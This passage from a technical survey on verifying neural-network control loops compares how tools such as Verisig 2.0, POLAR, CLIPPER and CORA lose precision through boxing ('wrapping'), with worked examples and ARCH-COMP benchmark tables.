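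However, the published construction apparently still doesn't capture how the controls depend on the state. It gives a plant with m control inputs m variables for its controls, which describe how the controls relate to each other. With a single control input, a structured zonotope is just an interval. For the double integrator discussed earlier, this would mean treating the control as independent of the state, which made the widths grow by a factor of 2.3 per step. Wang and colleagues likewise list the tool, JuliaReach, among those that combine a plant analyser with a range for the network's output.

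JuliaReach still produced good results. It was the first tool to analyse every problem in the 2021 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for reachability tools. The table compares it with Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues that replaces the network with a polynomial in the state.

| Problem | States | Control inputs | Hidden neurons | JuliaReach, seconds | Sherlock, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
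| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 500 | 93 | 526 |
| Tora | 4 | 1 | 300 | 2,040 | 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | 50 | 4 | diverged |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 220 | 29 | diverged |

For the last four problems, Schilling and colleagues had to change the networks' output layers so that Sherlock could read them. The changed controllers no longer meet the original specifications, so the comparison on these problems covers only running times and enclosures.

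The unicycle and Tora required splitting the initial set. Without splitting, the unicycle's final enclosure extended slightly beyond the target in one of the four coordinates. Splitting its initial set into 24 pieces completed the proof. Schilling and colleagues attribute the need for splitting to coarse zonotope bounds for these two networks. Losing the dependency between state and control may also contribute, since Sherlock keeps that dependency and needed no splitting for the unicycle, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

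*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes a method that preserves the dependence between state and control when passing sets between the network and plant analyses. The state has the form c + Az + r, where z contains the variables of a linear Taylor model and r lies in the remainder. The tool applies CROWN to N(c + Az + r), with both z and r as inputs. It forces CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the control is another linear Taylor model in the same z. The plant analyser can then cancel the control's effect against the state's. The shared slope makes the bounds looser than CROWN's usual ones, and the tool has to enclose any quadratic terms in a box before they enter the network.

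The paper adds that earlier tools of this kind typically pass only intervals, citing CROWN-Reach and POLAR. This description does not fit POLAR, which carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer.

### Wrapping between the layers

A layer's weight matrix W acts on a Taylor model in the same way as the plant's matrix. The polynomial part stays exact, but enclosing the remainder in a new box multiplies its widths by |W|. Boxing therefore loses cancellation between layers, just as it does between time steps, and this happens several times within each control step.

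By a rough calculation, boxing a hidden layer of 64 neurons can make the output box about ten times too wide. Suppose that all weights have the same size and random signs, and that the activation functions have equal slopes. An input error then reaches each output along 64 routes. Boxing adds the sizes of these 64 equal contributions, but their signed sum is typically only about 6.4 times the size of one. With three such hidden layers, the box is about 640 times too wide. Trained weights are not random, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

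The activation functions add to the remainder. Suppose a neuron's input has polynomial p and remainder I, and the program expands the activation function σ to second order around a point a. The output's remainder is then

$$\sigma'(a)\,I + \sigma''(a)\left(B(p-a)\,I + \tfrac{1}{2}I^2\right) + I_\sigma,$$

before truncation, where B gives an interval for a polynomial's range and I_σ bounds the error of the expansion. Ivanov and colleagues identify the interval for the polynomial as a major source of growth. It puts a box around a set that may be slanted.

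Their tool, Verisig 2.0, therefore applies preconditioning at every layer as well as in the plant. For each layer, it does the following:

1. Multiply the Taylor model by the weights and add the constants.
2. Factorise the linear part as QR.
3. Apply the activation functions to a model that contains only Q and the centre.
4. Insert R, the higher-order terms and the remainder into the result, which gives a single Taylor model for the next layer.

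The last step is necessary because the inner model contains most of the variation. If the program left the two models separate, preconditioning would achieve little after the first layer. The method needs differentiable activation functions, so it works for sigmoid and tanh networks but not ReLU networks.

### One deliberate wrap

Verisig 2.0 also uses a simple kind of shrink wrapping. If the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the Taylor model's total range, the tool replaces the whole model with its interval hull. The new model has a fresh variable for each coordinate and no remainder. This method discards every relation between the coordinates, but it does not depend on the flawed theorem that Bünger corrected, because an interval hull contains the set by definition. Ivanov and colleagues report that it lost no precision in their first experiments compared with the more elaborate standard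 method.

Adding a wrap can help because the remainder of a Taylor model does not capture the controller's corrections. The model stores one interval for the error in the state and another for the resulting error in the control, but not the relation between them. The plant analyser then has to add the two errors, even where the control would counteract the error in the state.

The double integrator with its single active neuron shows the size of this effect. Suppose that, at some step, the polynomial part has a range of ±0.01 in each coordinate and the remainder is ±0.0002, about 2% of the total. The table gives the position bound five steps later if no new errors arise.

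| Treatment | Position bound after five steps |
|---|---|
| Carry the remainder along unchanged | ±0.0154 from the remainder alone |
| Replace the model by a box once, at the start | ±0.0014 |
| Replace it by a box at every step | ±0.0188 |

After a single replacement, the former remainder is part of the polynomial, so the network's response applies to the whole set and shrinks it. But replacing the model at every step brings back ordinary wrapping. The thresholds of 10⁻⁶ and 1% are a compromise between these two errors.

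### What Verisig 2.0 achieved

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on 10 benchmarks with 17 different networks. They compared it with the original Verisig, which also carries Taylor models through the network but uses neither remedy there, and with ReachNN\* and NNV. ReachNN\* samples the network to fit a polynomial, and NNV uses *star sets*, which are polytopes stored as linear images of simpler ones.

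| Tool | Networks verified | Networks not verified | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Verisig | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| ReachNN\* | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 13 | 4 |

NNV's developers optimised it for ReLU networks, which this test did not include.

Verisig 2.0 and the other three tools all failed to verify a two-state system with a tanh network of two layers of 20 neurons. POLAR later verified this benchmark in 3 seconds, so the loop itself did not cause the failures.

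The fairest comparison is with the original Verisig. The new version verified five more networks and was usually faster. For a network with three layers of 100 neurons, the time fell from 1,063 seconds to 196 on one processor core and 51 on 40 cores. Verifying a racing car with 21 distance measurements took 3,654 seconds on one core instead of 52,021. Ivanov and colleagues did not test preconditioning and shrink wrapping separately, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

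Ivanov and colleagues also varied the size of the network that drives an underpowered car up a hill. The remainder for the car's position grew considerably faster with a larger network, and fell to zero whenever shrink wrapping occurred. The faster growth is consistent with wider layers losing more cancellation. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from it, however, because the growth also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets, which differ between controllers.

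### Symbolic remainders

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of the boxing between layers by adapting a method from solvers for differential equations. The method stores a remainder with the matrices that have acted on it and computes a box only at the end.

Let the network's input be p(x₀) + I₁, where x₀ is the loop's initial state. In layer i, let Wᵢ be the weights and Qᵢ the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients in the polynomials that approximate the activation functions. Together they act on a remainder as the matrix Φᵢ = QᵢWᵢ. After the first layer, the enclosure is

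$$q_1(x_0) + J_1 + \Phi_1 I_1.$$

Here q₁ is the new polynomial part. The interval J₁ collects the new errors, from approximating the activation functions, from truncation and from nonlinear terms that involve the remainder. The program stores Φ₁ and I₁ without multiplying them out. The second layer then gives

$$q_2(x_0) + J_2 + \Phi_2 J_1 + \Phi_2\Phi_1 I_1.$$

The program multiplies the two matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. J₁ now has its own stored matrix, and each further layer adds another term of this kind.

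For a small example, let all the linear coefficients be 1/2 and let the weights be

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then

$$\Phi_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Phi_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Phi_2\Phi_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

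The off-diagonal entries of the product cancel completely. Let I₁ be ±0.01 in both coordinates, and let J₁ and J₂ be ±0.001.

| Contribution to the output | Boxed at each layer | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Input remainder I₁ | 0.020, 0.010 | 0.010, 0.005 |
| First layer's error J₁ | 0.002, 0.001 | 0.002, 0.001 |
| Second layer's error J₂ | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.001 |
| Total | 0.023, 0.012 | 0.013, 0.007 |

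Each entry gives the largest error in the first output, then in the second. The improvement comes entirely from I₁, because J₁ has passed through only one matrix and J₂ through none.

The method takes more computation in deep networks. At layer i, the program multiplies all i - 1 stored matrices by Φᵢ, so the number of these multiplications grows with the square of the depth. A network of four layers needs 6, and one of 50 layers would need 1,225. Controllers usually have only a few layers, so the extra computation is small in practice.

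### Evidence from a quadrotor

The clearest evidence for symbolic remainders comes from a test in which Huang and colleagues turned POLAR's features on and off. POLAR's other new feature is a choice between approximating each activation function with a Taylor polynomial or with a *Bernstein polynomial*, which the program builds from the function's values at evenly spaced points. The plant was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 3 control inputs, and the network had three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The table shows the remainder's width in one coordinate after 50 control steps, using polynomials of degree 4.

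| Half-width of initial set | Neither feature | Bernstein only | Symbolic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

For the two smallest initial sets, symbolic remainders made the final remainder about eight times narrower. They also reduced the running time, for example from 431 to 304 seconds in the second row, because the plant analyser had smaller sets to propagate. This reduction in width is well below the factor of 640 from the random-sign estimate. Much of the remainder probably comes from errors that arise late in the network or in the plant, where there is less wrapping to avoid.

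For the third initial set, the factor falls to about five. In the last row, symbolic remainders are no longer enough without Bernstein polynomials. Even with both features, doubling the initial half-width from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the final remainder 46 times wider. Errors from approximating nonlinear functions evidently dominate as the set grows.

Verisig 2.0 could not complete the analysis of the same quadrotor. It needed more than five hours for the first three control steps, and at the fourth the remainders of the network's outputs reached 10¹⁵. POLAR completed all 50 steps in 1,271 seconds from the largest initial set. Verisig 2.0's preconditioning at every layer was therefore not enough for this network, although the two tools also differ in other ways.

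### What happens at the end of the network

The remainders do not stay symbolic from one control step to the next. POLAR and its successor use the same algorithm, which ends by enclosing all the stored terms in a single interval for each control input. The plant analyser receives a polynomial in the initial state plus this interval.

Boxing at this point may cause little wrapping, since a controller often has only one or a few outputs. The larger problem is losing the relation between the state's remainder and the control's, which is also why Verisig 2.0's deliberate wrap is worthwhile. In each step of the double integrator, the polynomial part shrinks by more than a third, but the remainder grows by a factor of 2.3. An error of 10⁻⁶ would therefore exceed 1 after 17 steps, even with no wrapping inside the network.

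If the program kept the symbols while it computed the plant's response, the two contributions could cancel, and this remainder would shrink together with the polynomial part. The program would then need to store matrices for the whole loop, and their number would grow with every control step, like the generators of a zonotope. A tool can sometimes manage without this, as the 50 steps of the quadrotor show. Growth by a factor of 2.3 per step would have multiplied any error by more than 10¹⁸ over those steps, so the loss must be much milder there.

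*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) studies controllers that compute their output by gradient descent, so the program has to follow a long series of updates. It combines the two remedies, shrink wrapping and symbolic remainders, because Taylor model arithmetic turns into interval analysis once the remainders become large.

### The 2023 comparison

POLAR-Express, the successor to POLAR, can process the neurons of a layer in parallel and bounds ReLUs more tightly. It uses the fact that the Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU never lies below the ReLU and is farthest above it at zero. For inputs between -1 and 1, the polynomial of degree 2 is ((z + 1)/2)², which is 1/4 at zero. Shifting it down by 1/8 leaves an error of ±1/8. The error is ±1/4 for the best straight line and ±1/16 for the best parabola. The Bernstein polynomial is therefore less accurate than the best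 parabola, but the program can write it down without any search.

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools or combinations of tools. POLAR-Express settled all 29 tasks. The hardest was a 12-state quadrotor whose controller has three layers of 64 neurons. POLAR was tested on the same benchmark.

| Tool | Result on the quadrotor | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express, 12 threads | reached the target, proved | 529 |
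| JuliaReach | enclosure exploded after 25 steps | 61 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | failed after 3 steps | 370 |
| NNV | failed after 1 step | 326 |
| Verisig 2.0 | failed during the first step | 17,940 |
| CORA | enclosure missed simulated runs | 2,219 |
| RINO | division by zero | none given |

(In the 2021 test, Verisig 2.0 had completed three steps.)

This comparison tests whole tools, so it provides little evidence about wrapping itself. The failures of CORA and RINO were software faults. The tools also use different plant solvers, set types and approximations of the network, and Wang and colleagues tuned each tool's settings by hand. The ranking also depends on the problem. For attitude control of a rigid body with 6 states, CORA needed 1.9 seconds and POLAR-Express 8.6. JuliaReach's 25 steps, against 3 for the plain interval hand-over, are consistent with a benefit from preserving the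 state's Taylor model, but only a test of separate features, like the one on POLAR, could confirm it.

### How boxes return through the neurons' input ranges

Some methods express the bounds at every step as functions of the initial state, which removes direct wrapping because they never restart from a simpler set. But these methods still need a range for each neuron's input to bound the activation function, and many tools compute this range from boxes.

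The double integrator with a limited motor shows the effect. Its single neuron has the input z = 0.3 - 0.4p - 0.8v, and the cart's starting state lies in a square with sides of 1 centered on the origin. We want to bound the velocity after two steps from above by a linear function of the starting state. The upper bound on the ReLU is again the line between its values at the two ends of the range of z.

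At the first step, the range of z is known exactly, from -0.3 to 0.9. The table shows the results of using different ranges at the second step. In the first three rows, the program substitutes the first step's bounds into the second step's bounds and never restarts from a box.

| Source of the range for z | Range of z | Velocity bound |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | -0.20 to 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Interval hull of the true set | -0.28 to 0.82 | 0.38 |
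| Box that the tool computed | -0.44 to 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Same box, and restarting from it | -0.44 to 0.82 | 0.60 |

The true maximum is 0.30, so the linear bounds are exact when the range of z is exact. Taking the range from the interval hull raises the bound to 0.38, only because the box contains combinations of position and velocity that the cart cannot reach and the ReLU's upper line has to allow for them. Wrapping causes this increase, although it appears as relaxation error. The computed box raises the bound slightly further because the relaxation in the first step had already enlarged the box. Keeping the bounds symbolic still removes most of the error that restarting from the box would cause, but 0.12 of the original 0.30 remains.

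Akinwande and colleagues describe this arrangement in their tool CLIPPER. A first pass computes a box for every time step. The symbolic pass then uses these boxes to compute its bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms, and uses plain interval bounds inside the controller to compute its bounds on the activation functions. They note that the same arrangement is common in network verification, where interval bounds often provide the ranges for linear bounds, and in solvers that encode several time steps as one optimisation problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* proposes a similar combination for computing backwards from a target, in which the step-by-step analysis runs first and its boxes become the domains of the multi-step problem.

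Taylor models have the same weakness. Ivanov and colleagues and Huang and colleagues bound each neuron's input by an interval before they approximate the activation function. POLAR's symbolic remainders do not avoid this. POLAR keeps Φ₁I₁ symbolic for the linear part of the next layer, but it also has to box a copy to compute the nonlinear terms and the approximation error. Any excess width in this copy enters J₂. For a smooth activation function and a cubic Taylor polynomial, the error bound grows with roughly the fourth power of the input range, so a range that is 20% too wide about doubles the bound. The wider remainder then widens the next range. This feedback could explain why Taylor model tools often work well for initial sets up to a certain size and then fail abruptly.

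Exact hybrid zonotopes avoid the problem, as Zhang and Xu showed, because they exclude the part of the ReLU's graph that the true inputs never reach. Other methods can address it directly by computing the input ranges symbolically as well. In the double integrator, substituting the first step's linear bounds into the formula for z gives its exact range, -0.20 to 0.50.

However, every neuron at every step then needs its own calculation back to the initial state. For a network with 40 neurons and 50 control steps, this takes about 51,000 single-step calculations, compared with 2,000 if each neuron's range comes from the box at its own step. An alternative is to split the set, as Akinwande and colleagues do at an intermediate step. They rerun the box computation from each piece, which gives smaller boxes and therefore tighter bounds on the neurons and the plant at all later steps.

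## How much does wrapping cost present tools?

Published comparisons of current tools do not measure the effect of wrapping on its own. The best clue comes from three tasks in which a vehicle turns, where a tool that stores boxes took 3 to 14 times as long as one that stores polynomial zonotopes. The two tools also differ in other ways, so wrapping could explain most of this gap or only a little.

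### The 2026 competition

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server. The tools carry different sets from one control step to the next:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models and combines them with CROWN's linear bounds on the network.
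- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes inside the network.
- immrax, which builds on the interval methods of Jafarpour and colleagues, uses either boxes or polytopes that follow a linear approximation of the loop.

In the table, "refuted" means the tool found a run that violates the specification, "open" means the analysis was inconclusive, and a dash means no result is listed.

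| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Tora, 3 controllers | 4 | proved | proved | proved | 2 proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | proved | proved | proved | – |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | all cases settled | all cases settled | half the cases settled | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved | proved | proved | refuted |
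| Double pendulum, 2 controllers | 4 | 1 refuted, 1 open | 1 refuted, 1 proved | 1 refuted, 1 proved | – |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted | refuted | refuted | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved | proved | proved | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved | proved | open | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | – | open | – |
| Navigation, 2 controllers | 4 | proved | proved | 1 proved | 1 proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | proved for a smaller initial set | open | – | – |

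immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of once per control step, which is why it refuted the single pendulum. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list its result as falsified in a table but as verified in the text.

Of these results, only immrax's proof of the cruise control benchmark used plain boxes. The proof took 0.12 seconds, less time than any other tool took, so wrapping is evidently not a serious problem on that benchmark.

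The 2025 edition used the same benchmarks and server. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the four tools above and NNV, which uses star sets and did not return in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues found the results of the returning tools essentially unchanged. JuliaReach became much faster after a rewrite of its Taylor model libraries, for example taking 66 seconds instead of 232 on one Tora task.

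Two of the hardest benchmarks may involve wrapping. The cart-pole's network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second run. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. This would fit the earlier calculation, which showed that boxing more often loses more cancellation. But the looseness could also come from the new relaxation error that every control step adds.

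In the docking benchmark, CORA's enclosure explodes although simulated runs look stable. The possible causes are relaxation error in the network, lost dependencies and order reduction. Relaxation of the plant is not a cause, because the plant is linear. The specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance, cannot make the reachable set wider, although Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to it.

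### CLIPPER and its competitors

CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, compares boxes with richer sets more directly. It treats the plant like additional layers of the network. For each nonlinear term in the plant, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, it computes linear lower and upper bounds over the current box, then passes bounds through the plant and network together.

The resulting limits on each coordinate form the next box. CLIPPER uses the symbolic pass and the splitting described in the previous section only if these boxes are too loose to prove the specification.

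Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition. They converted the plants to discrete time with the forward Euler method, which updates the state by adding its current rate of change times the step length. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool was inconclusive or did not support the task.

| Task | States | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
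|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Tora 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Tora 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Tora 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Airplane | 12 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
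| Quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – |

CLIPPER solved 10 tasks, CORA 8, immrax 7, and CROWN-Reach and OvertPoly 4 each. OvertPoly encodes the whole loop as a mixed-integer program and requires ReLU networks, which rules out most of the tasks. CORA had the smallest final set on six tasks, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each.

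The specifications of Tora 2, Tora 3, the single pendulum and the airplane do not hold in discrete time, so "solved" means only that a tool computed the sets for these tasks, and the times cover only that computation. In continuous time, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the first three specifications.

The conversion to discrete time also changed how well the tools did. In the 2026 competition, CORA proved attitude control in 5.2 seconds and the quadrotor in 33, but it solved neither in discrete time. CROWN-Reach proved cruise control, the unicycle and both navigation tasks in the competition, but none of them in discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code for discrete time, but kept its competition settings. A failure in this table is therefore weak evidence about a tool's set type.

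### Does rotation explain CORA's lead?

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues call wrapping the "likely reason", because the reachable set rotates as the vehicle's heading changes and CLIPPER represents sets only as boxes.

The vehicle's equations support this explanation only in part. Let x and y be the position, θ the heading and v the speed. Small errors in these quantities then follow

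$$\delta x' = \cos\theta\,\delta v - v\sin\theta\,\delta\theta, \qquad \delta y' = \sin\theta\,\delta v + v\cos\theta\,\delta\theta.$$

The right-hand sides contain no position errors, so the plant alone shears a set of positions rather than rotating it, and the direction of the shear changes with the heading. Boxing loses some cancellation when a sine or cosine changes sign, but the resulting excess adds up without compounding.

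It can compound once the network reads the position and steers accordingly. For example, let a vehicle drive along the x-axis at 1 metre per second, and let its controller set the turning rate to -y - 1.5θ every 0.2 seconds. For small angles, the loop matrix for y and θ is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral radius of A is 0.86, but that of |A| is 1.1. The true set therefore shrinks by 14% per step on average, while the boxes grow by 10% per step. Over the 50 steps of the unicycle task, the boxes would grow more than a hundredfold. The benchmark's own controller has different gains, so this example only shows that the wrapping effect can be large. The effect depends on the controller as well as on the turning vehicle.

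Two other results favour the explanation. The Tora tasks involve a cart on a spring, whose oscillation also turns the set, and CORA had the smallest final set on all three. (The printed parameters for Tora 1 can't be the ones the tools used, though. With a step of one second, every run leaves the safe region at the third step, yet five tools proved the task.)

The other result comes from immrax, which used boxes in the discrete-time comparison and failed on both navigation tasks, even after splitting the initial positions into a 15 × 15 grid. In the 2026 competition, it used moving polytopes with the same grid and verified the navigation task with the more robust controller. Among published results, these two runs come closest to changing only the set type within one tool, but they also model time and feedback differently.

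Other results show how much else affects the comparison:

- CLIPPER had the smaller final set on Navigation 1, even though it stores boxes. It had refined its analysis more, so the final sizes do not reveal how much wrapping there was before refinement.
- The two navigation tasks have the same plant and initial set. Only the controller differs, yet CORA needed 265.1 seconds for one and 7.4 for the other.
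- CLIPPER was 120 times faster than CORA on cruise control, where the cars drive in a straight line. Gaps of 3 to 14 times are small by comparison. (CORA also ran this task with fewer generators than usual, because its normal setting crashed.)
- Changing only the bounds on the unicycle's plant made CLIPPER's box at step 15 smaller by a factor of 3.3 in volume. All versions in this test used boxes, and none of them split the set.

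The tools ran on the same workstation, but CLIPPER computes its bounds in parallel on a graphics processor, which makes the times harder to interpret. CORA also splits sets by its own rules.

Akinwande and colleagues report that most of the relevant relaxation error in these benchmarks comes from the plant. In the unicycle's network, only 7 of the 500 neurons were undecided during the first pass, so the network is unlikely to be the cause of the loose boxes. The looseness could still come from wrapping, the plant's relaxation, or both. Wrapping probably contributes to CORA's lead, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

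### An experiment that would isolate wrapping

To measure wrapping, an experiment should change the set type and keep everything else fixed. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, instead kept the set type (polynomial zonotopes), order reduction and step size fixed and changed only how the program approximates nonlinear functions. One version used Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near one point, and the other used Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range.

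When the plant was a polynomial, neither version needed an approximation, and their results agreed to the last bit in 280 paired runs. This confirms that the versions differed only in their approximations. For the other systems, Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 allowed initial sets 2% to 67% wider. The gain is modest given that the approximation error for a single function can be more than 20 times smaller. Xie and Alanwar attribute the limit to the set representation, which stores remainders in a box. Their explanation suggests that wrapping matters even in a tool with rich sets, but they did not test it by varying the representation.

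They also tried plain interval arithmetic, which did not prove safety in any of their six safe test cases. This result does not isolate the effect of wrapping either, because interval arithmetic also loses dependencies within each step.

A clean comparison would need the following:

1. Use one loop, one initial set and no splitting. A linear plant is best at first, because it has no relaxation error of its own.
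2. Use the same type of bounds for each neuron, and combine the control with the state before computing any ranges.
3. In one version, replace the set by its interval hull after every control step. In the other, keep the full zonotope without order reduction.
4. Compare the interval hulls of both results, so that the final shape does not affect the measurement.

Wider boxes also loosen the neuron bounds, so the zonotope version should run twice, once with the box version's neuron bounds and once with its own. The box version's bounds are valid because the zonotope always lies inside the corresponding box. The first run isolates the direct effect of the set's shape, and the second adds the effect of tighter relaxations.

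The double integrator with the limited motor is small enough to do this by hand, starting from the same square as before. All three versions enclose the ReLU in the parallel band described for zonotopes. The table gives the width in position, then in velocity.

| Step | True set | Boxes | Zonotope, neuron bounds from the boxes | Zonotope, own neuron bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55, 0.60 | 1.66, 0.93 | 1.66, 0.93 | 1.66, 0.93 |
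| 2 | 1.40, 0.57 | 2.26, 1.18 | 1.82, 0.75 | 1.70, 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.64 | 3.08, 1.59 | 1.81, 1.12 | 1.28, 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.48 | 4.28, 2.18 | 2.08, 1.42 | 0.73, 0.63 |

At step 4, changing only the shape from a box to a zonotope cuts the position range from 4.28 to 2.08. Letting the zonotope version compute its own neuron bounds cuts it further, to 0.73. By then its range for the neuron's input no longer includes zero, so the neuron is exactly linear and adds no more error. In the box version, the input range still includes zero, and the neuron's error band widens at every step. A test that kept the neuron bounds fixed would therefore miss much of the widening that wrapping causes.

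The same test on the unicycle and navigation tasks would also need identical bounds on the plant's sine and cosine terms. Adding a version with order reduction would show how much of the advantage remains in practice. The experimenter could then let each version split the initial set until it proves the specification, and compare the computing times.

### Richer sets or larger systems

For a plant with 12 states, a box needs 24 numbers, a linear Taylor model needs 180, and a cubic one needs more than 5,000. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* notes that the polynomials also change in length during the calculation, which makes them poorly suited to graphics processors. Its method therefore fixes the size of each Taylor model by allowing only linear or restricted quadratic terms.

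The airplane and attitude tasks seem to show this trade-off, because CLIPPER solved them and CORA did not. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures to a representation that needs more computation as the number of states and the size of the network grow. But CORA's competition results on attitude control and the 12-state quadrotor show that polynomial zonotopes can handle systems of this size, at least in continuous time. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor despite its simpler sets.

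Simple sets have a clearer advantage when the network is large and the plant is small. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system with two state variables and a convolutional network that processes images. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of these, although one of its three methods uses a bound on the stopping distance instead of analyzing the network. The image experiments took 120 hours of GPU time.

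Refinement can recover some of the precision that boxes lose, but it adds computation time. On the unicycle, the tighter plant bounds that shrank the box 3.3-fold took 88 seconds to compute instead of 12. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, but took 15% to 25% longer. Splitting at a later step helps because it divides a box that has already accumulated surplus states.

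Tools that use richer sets also rely on splitting. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds, about 100 times as long as CORA. For the harder navigation controller, CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces, and CORA also needed repeated splitting.
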